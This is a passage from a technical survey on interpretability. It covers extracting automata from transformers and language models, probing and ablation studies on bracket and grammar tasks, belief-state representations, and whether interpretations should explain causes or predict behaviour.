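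One example is the language made up of the empty string, `()`, `()()` and so on. The model rejects both `(` and `)`, so the first table may put them in the same state, and the resulting automaton accepts only the empty string. The sample, however, permits an opening bracket at the start. The algorithm prompts the model with `(` and gets `()`, which the automaton rejects. Since `()` is correct and `))` is not, `(` and `)` need different states. Separating them gives the automaton the correct three states.

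The procedure stops when the automaton agrees with every label in the sample. If the sample is large enough, the automaton will very probably give entirely correct labels for nearly all the strings that the model generates. This guarantee is weaker than that of an equivalence query, but it applies to the model's own distribution, so the observer does not have to invent a source of wrong strings.

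### Automata extracted from transformers

The experiments used 11 regular languages whose smallest automata have between 2 and 86 states. Six came from a standard benchmark of small automata, one was the language of strings with an odd number of 1s, and four were nested-bracket languages with two to four types of bracket and a maximum depth of 2, 3 or 4. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on each, then applied the algorithm using the min-p rule with a cut-off of 0.05. At that cut-off, the standard form of the rule keeps a symbol if it is at least 5% as probable as the most probable one.

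The table shows the average number of states that the algorithm found over ten runs, for five of the languages.

| Language | States in the correct automaton | Found with 10 strings | Found with 100 | Found with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bracket types, depth 2 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 bracket types, depth 4 | 32 | 21.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 3 bracket types, depth 3 | 41 | 32.5 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
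| 4 bracket types, depth 3 | 86 | 37.4 | 85.6 | 86.0 |
| Odd number of 1s | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 18.3 |

For the bracket languages, 100 strings were enough to recover all or very nearly all of the automaton, because the strings had next-symbol labels. When the researchers ran ordinary L* on the same languages with only "in" and "out" labels, it had not recovered the automaton after 1,000 strings. About 99.5% of those strings were correct, so they provided few counterexamples.

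The transformer, not the algorithm, is at fault in the last row. All 1,000 strings it generated had an odd number of 1s, so checking its outputs would have found nothing wrong. But some of the labels did not fit the two-state automaton. Labels record every option the model would allow at each step, including those not used in the generated string.

The algorithm extracted an automaton with 26 states from 1,000 strings in under ten seconds. Comparing this automaton with the correct one took another 16 seconds and gave 1,000 strings on which the two differed. The transformer misclassified 987 of them. For instance, it rejected a string with a single 1 followed by ten 0s and accepted another with two 1s.

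Imperfectly trained bracket models had similar hidden errors. One accepted eight correctly closed pairs followed by a stray closing bracket, and the automaton extracted from it had 189 states instead of eight. Longer training removed such errors from every model except the one for odd numbers of 1s.

Extra states are strong evidence that a model departs from the intended rule. The algorithm adds a state only after the model has treated two beginnings differently, so a model that yields 26 states cannot have a two-state language. A match is weaker evidence that the model follows the rule, because with only 100 strings, the same transformer appeared to follow it in every run.

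### Larger models and practical limits

Bhattamishra and colleagues also tried two of Meta's language models that process text byte by byte, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The prompts described a language and gave examples, and the models could output only the language's two symbols and a line break. From 100 labelled strings, the algorithm extracted automata that correctly predicted every label on 94% to 100% of new strings.

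Most of these automata were far from the intended ones. For one type of bracket nested to a depth of at most 4, the correct automaton has six states, but the algorithm produced automata with 53 states for the smaller model and 99 for the larger. The smaller model often left one or two brackets open, as in `((())`, and sometimes went deeper than 4. It did not seem to close brackets that were never opened, as in `())`. The observer can discover such a pattern without having thought of it in advance.

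Predictions from the bracket automata were less reliable for strings longer than those in the sample. The models were wrong about 83% to 85% of the first 500 strings on which the extracted and intended automata differed.

With two types of bracket, fewer than 30% of the larger model's strings were correct, and the algorithm had found over 1,000 states without producing an automaton that fitted the sample. This is typical of poorly trained models, whose errors follow no compact rule. Their automata can therefore have thousands of states, and some runs had not finished after a day. This makes analysis slowest for the models an observer most needs information about.

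A large vocabulary makes this worse, because the algorithm has to try every symbol from every state. With 1,000 states and 1,000 continuations in the table, a vocabulary of two symbols requires about 2 million membership queries, and one of 50,000 requires about 50 billion. Most language models also work with chunks of text called tokens, and can split the same text in several ways. The extracted automaton then describes sequences of tokens, and may accept one sequence but reject another that spells the same text.

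The guarantee also requires the model's language to be regular. If a model followed the nested rule at every depth, the algorithm would keep finding new states as deeper strings appeared in the sample. A recurrent network with a fixed memory meets this requirement, but its automaton is usually far too large to extract.

Another assumption is that every permitted symbol can lead to a complete string. Iturbide and colleagues found that this assumption can fail when they restricted GPT-2, an early language model, to writing decimals between 0 and 1. When the model could choose only from the 200 most probable tokens at each step, 43% of its attempts reached a point where it had no permitted way to continue or stop. The only strings it could complete were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. When it always chose the most probable token, the only string in its language was 0.5.

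The extracted automaton therefore depends on the cut-off as well as the model, and a small change in the cut-off can greatly alter the result. Bhattamishra and colleagues asked the 1-billion-parameter model for repetitions of `10`, using a rule that keeps the most probable symbols until their combined probability reaches a set level. The extracted automaton differed from the correct one on only two strings when the level was 0.9, but had more than 500 errors when it was 0.95.

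An observer can avoid the cut-off by learning the probabilities too. *An L\* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages* (Pasti, Karagöz and colleagues, 2024) extends L* to automata that attach a weight, such as a probability, to each transition. If a deterministic finite automaton exists for the weighted language, the method finds the smallest one exactly. But it still needs answers to equivalence queries, and some weighted languages can be generated by a finite automaton but not by a deterministic one.

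## Do a network's internal activations reveal which rule it will follow?

Two networks that label every familiar bracket string correctly may still label `())(` differently. We could predict this only from a difference in how they compute their labels.

### Probing and ablation

The usual way to look for such a difference is probing. Researchers run many strings through a trained network and record its activations. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the string from the activations, such as the number of open brackets. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If it succeeds on new strings, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form.

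The network may still not use that information. To find out, researchers can remove the information or disable a component (ablation), copy in activations from another string (patching), or push the activations in a chosen direction (steering), and then see how the output changes.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) tested small transformers trained on nested strings with 20 to 40 types of bracket. A probe could estimate the current nesting depth from the network's activations, but removing the directions the probe relied on made almost no difference to the network's accuracy. The network depended on attention, the weights with which it draws information from earlier symbols. Blocking the single attention link to the opening bracket that had to be matched cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage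 points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link.

The important link also held on strings longer and deeper than those in training, while the depth probe became much less accurate. However, further interventions suggested that depth information helps the network find the right opening bracket, so the failed ablation did not show that the network never uses this information.

Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, got the opposite result when six types of bracket were interleaved and each type had to be nested separately. After Singh removed one depth direction, the network handled almost no strings correctly from start to finish. The tasks may explain the difference. In Singh's, a closing bracket is legal whenever a bracket of its type is open, so the network needs to know how many of each type are open. Singh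 edited only the final activations, just before the output, so the experiment shows that the output step uses the depth direction but not how the network worked out the depth.

### What 270 bracket classifiers learned

Li and colleagues asked whether anything observable on familiar strings predicts which rule a network will follow. Each of their training strings satisfied both bracket rules or neither. They trained 270 transformers, covering 18 combinations of layers (one, two or three), attention heads per layer (two or four) and weight decay (three strengths), which shrinks a network's weights during training. The 15 networks in each combination differed in their initial weights and the order of their training data. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings that also satisfied both rules or neither.

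The test used 1,000 strings like `))((`, which are "true" under the equal-count rule and "false" under the nested rule. Sixty-six networks output "true" for every string. Twenty-eight output "false" for at least 90% of the strings, but only three of those did so for all 1,000.

In Li and colleagues' counts, most networks with two or three layers rejected between 10% and 90% of the test strings, so they followed neither rule exactly. This suggests that a network can follow a rule partially. Li and colleagues concluded instead that following a rule is all or nothing, because the networks clustered around the two rules when plotted by their answers.

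A third cluster contained 18 one-layer networks that judged the test strings by their first symbol, answering "true" if it was an opening bracket. They cannot have used this heuristic alone on familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the negative examples. Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar data. Many other one-layer networks seemed to go through the same stage, but the heuristic persisted only in networks trained without weight decay.

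Another possible explanation is that the networks answer "true" when a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening bracket. This rule fits all the training data, because every nested string starts with an opening bracket. The test strings always have equal numbers, so only the first symbol would affect the answer. The networks might therefore be applying one rule everywhere, and we cannot distinguish this from a suppressed heuristic by their answers alone.

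### Attention heads that track nesting

To predict from a network's internals which rule it would follow, Li and colleagues measured how much attention each head paid to each bracket from the end-of-string marker, where the network produces its label. They called a position a violation if the string contained more closing than opening brackets by that point. For example, the third and fourth positions are violations in the training string `()))`, but only the third is in `())(((`.

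Some heads separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both. There were two main kinds:

- Violation-detecting heads attend to the violations. In `())(((`, they attend to the third position.
- Sign-matching heads attend to violations if the string ends in one, and otherwise to the other positions. In `()))` they attend to the last two positions, but in `())(((` they attend to every position except the third.

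None of the one-layer networks had such a head or learned the nested rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with a head of this type rejected more than half of the test strings. Of all the deeper networks that rejected more than half, 68% had such a head. Some of the other 32% may have used evenly spread attention, which earlier work had shown to be enough for checking nesting. However, a network can reject more than half of the test strings without following the nested rule, for example if it rejects only 60%.

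Li and colleagues also tried to identify the networks in the nested cluster. They compared how well the heads, five general attention statistics, and the training settings alone did this. The scores below give the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen network from the nested cluster above a randomly chosen one from outside it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Information used | Networks with familiar settings | Networks with unseen settings |
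|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If similar networks have already been tested, how a network was trained is a better guide to which rule it will follow than its activations are. The activations become useful when no network with the same combination of depth and weight decay has been tested.

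### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues then made every head attend equally to all earlier symbols. Networks with violation-detecting heads rejected fewer of the test strings, as expected if those heads help apply the nested rule. Networks with sign-matching heads rejected more. Sign-matching heads are more common in networks that lean towards the nested rule, but they make the networks follow it less closely.

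A plausible reason is that an equal-count string never ends in a violation, so a sign-matching head directs attention away from the violations that should make the network answer "false". Spreading the head's attention evenly restores some attention to them. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads are either a side effect of learning the nested rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

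This result depends on sorting the heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings favoured violations on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers instead sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either kind tended to reduce rejections. An observer with only familiar strings could have used the heads to predict the rule, but would not have known which heads worked against it.

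Testing ablation on familiar strings would not have helped much either. Accuracy on those strings fell by only 0.6% on average, and the size of the fall correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on unfamiliar strings. Other parts of the network may compensate for an ablated head on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones.

### The same method with English questions

The second experiment used 79 transformers that were trained to turn statements into questions and differed essentially only in their random seeds. Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three layers that, just before the question began, gave more than 20% of their attention to the main auxiliary. Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head.

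Of those 59, 76% favoured the hierarchical rule on the deciding sentences, and 85% of all the networks that favoured it had the heads. These figures imply that 53 of the 79 networks favoured the hierarchical rule, so always guessing "hierarchical" would be right 67% of the time. Guessing based on whether a network has the heads would be right about 72% of the time.

The attention pattern also does not reveal the rule directly. In the familiar sentences, the main auxiliary is always the first one, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would pass the same test. Ablating the heads changed the networks' preference for the hierarchical rule by less than one percentage point on average, and the networks still answered every familiar sentence correctly. The heads correlate with the rule, but there is no evidence that the networks need them to apply it.

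### Belief states

Other researchers start from a theory of what a good predictor needs to track. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses training data from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols, and its belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

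One of their examples is a sequence that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. Before seeing any symbols, an observer who does not know where the sequence starts gives each position in the pattern a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is 1, it was either the fixed 1 or the random bit. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, because the random bit is 1 only half the time, so the probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3.

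Two belief states can give the same prediction for the next symbol. Before the observer has seen any symbols, 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after 01, but the observer then knows that the next symbol is random and the one after it is 0.

Shai and colleagues used linear regression to decode belief states from small transformers. The possible beliefs for a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, form a fractal inside a triangle, and the decoded beliefs reproduced it. The fractal emerged gradually during training and disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which string. In a second process, the distances between decoded beliefs closely matched those between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). Differences in next-symbol predictions explained the decoded distances much less well (R² = 0.31).

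These tests used strings from the process that generated the training data. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks used the decoded beliefs to update their predictions. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) intervened on the Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. Steering the network with the most accurate probe, by moving the activations along the probe's directions, had almost no effect on the output. Steering with a second probe, whose decoding error was about 42 times larger, changed the output mostly as the theory predicted.

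The difference comes from how regression chooses its weights. If we describe the activations by directions that vary independently, the weight on each one is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights, which is zero in ordinary regression. Suppose a useful direction has covariance 0.5 and variance 1, while a nearly constant one has covariance 0.0001 and variance 0.000001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 100, so the nearly constant direction dominates. If λ/n is 0.01, the weights become about 0.495 and 0.01. Testing the probe on held-out strings did not expose the problem, because the unpenalised probe was still the more accurate one.

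This does not refute the original finding, since the second probe shows that the network uses something closely related to belief states. But the network may be using only the next-symbol probabilities. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that, in Mess3, belief states and next-symbol probabilities can each be calculated from the other with a linear formula.

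Balcells and colleagues extended the work to six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The language models read 20,000 symbols from each of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them from families designed for the study. Belief states could be decoded with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Steering the last ten positions towards another belief state moved the language models' output towards the predictions implied by that belief, while inserting a random belief did not.

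Here too, the effect could come from the part of the belief that gives the next-symbol probabilities. The data were new to the models, but the researchers fitted a separate probe to each sequence. They showed that similar structure appears on unfamiliar data, but they didn't show that an observer could use it to predict what a model will do with another kind of data.

### Grammar symbols inside transformers

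Allen-Zhu and Li (*Physics of Language Models*, 2023) trained transformers on strings of up to 729 symbols from context-free grammars with seven levels, then probed the networks for the placeholders from which the grammar had derived each symbol. For the hardest grammar, a probe of a standard GPT-2-style network was right 86% to 100% of the time, depending on the level. A probe of a randomly initialised network was right 45% to 71% of the time, so part of a probe's success can come from the probe and the input rather than from anything the network has learned.

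Attention also tended to link the end of one phrase to the ends of neighbouring phrases. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to dynamic programming, a method that parses a long string by combining results for shorter stretches. The network may use a similar procedure, but attention patterns and probes are not enough to establish that it relies on one.

Good decoding on correct strings also did not guarantee good behaviour on damaged ones. When the researchers corrupted the beginning of a string, for example by randomly changing 15% of its symbols, networks trained only on correct strings were bad at completing it. Adding errors to the training data made them much more robust.

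In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) tested networks on sentences with a rare tree shape, one of 1,872 the grammar allowed, which occurred in about 1 in 8,000 training sentences. As the networks' loss on these sentences fell in stages, the placeholders needed for each stage became decodable. But Parley trained the probes that decoded them on sentences of the same rare shape. The result therefore links the decoded placeholders to success on such sentences, but does not show that an observer could have predicted that success from common sentences.

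A transformer can store each level's placeholders in a separate linear part of its activations. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct such transformers by hand in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*. Their proof does not show that training produces such a network.

### Should an interpretation explain causes or predict behaviour?

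Under the causal standard, a network has a rule only if the internal states that represent the rule help to produce its answers. This is close to the philosophical view that a speaker's grammar should match the causal structure behind their judgements. The best argument for the causal standard is that a mere correlate can stop being predictive without warning. The heads that Li and colleagues studied became less reliable when the training settings changed, and Emneby and colleagues' best probe read a quantity from directions that had almost no effect on the output. By contrast, the attention link that Sharma and colleagues found to be necessary remained intact on longer and deeper strings. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which causal features predicted a model's errors on unfamiliar data better than non-causal ones.

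Li and colleagues defend a predictive standard, under which an interpretation succeeds if it correctly forecasts what the network does with new input. Their best argument is that observers usually want to know what the network will do, and that interventions can be a poor guide to this. An ablation may have little effect on familiar strings but a large effect on unfamiliar ones, and an intervention can push activations to values that never occur naturally. They compare their method to genetics, where a trait such as red hair can help predict a person's response to painkillers even if nobody knows the mechanism.

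The predictive standard is more relevant to the question of which rule a network will follow, but it is hard to apply where it would be most useful. Li and colleagues could show that the attention heads they examined predicted the rule only because they had tested hundreds of similar networks on the deciding strings. Anyone who has those strings can test a network on them without looking inside it. Looking inside is most useful when nobody has thought of the deciding string, but then an observer may not know which attention pattern to look for. The general attention statistics avoid that problem, but the researchers had to fit them to networks whose behaviour they already knew.

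Causal evidence can help in that situation because it can suggest which strings to try. *When models manipulate manifolds*, a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues that Li and colleagues discuss, did this with a language model's counting. The researchers used the model's attention patterns to predict a specific way the counting should fail, then built an input that acted on the model like a visual illusion. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) also combines the two standards. In this benchmark, a proposed set of internal states must predict transitions between states on held-out data, and changing a state must alter the network's predictions in the expected way.
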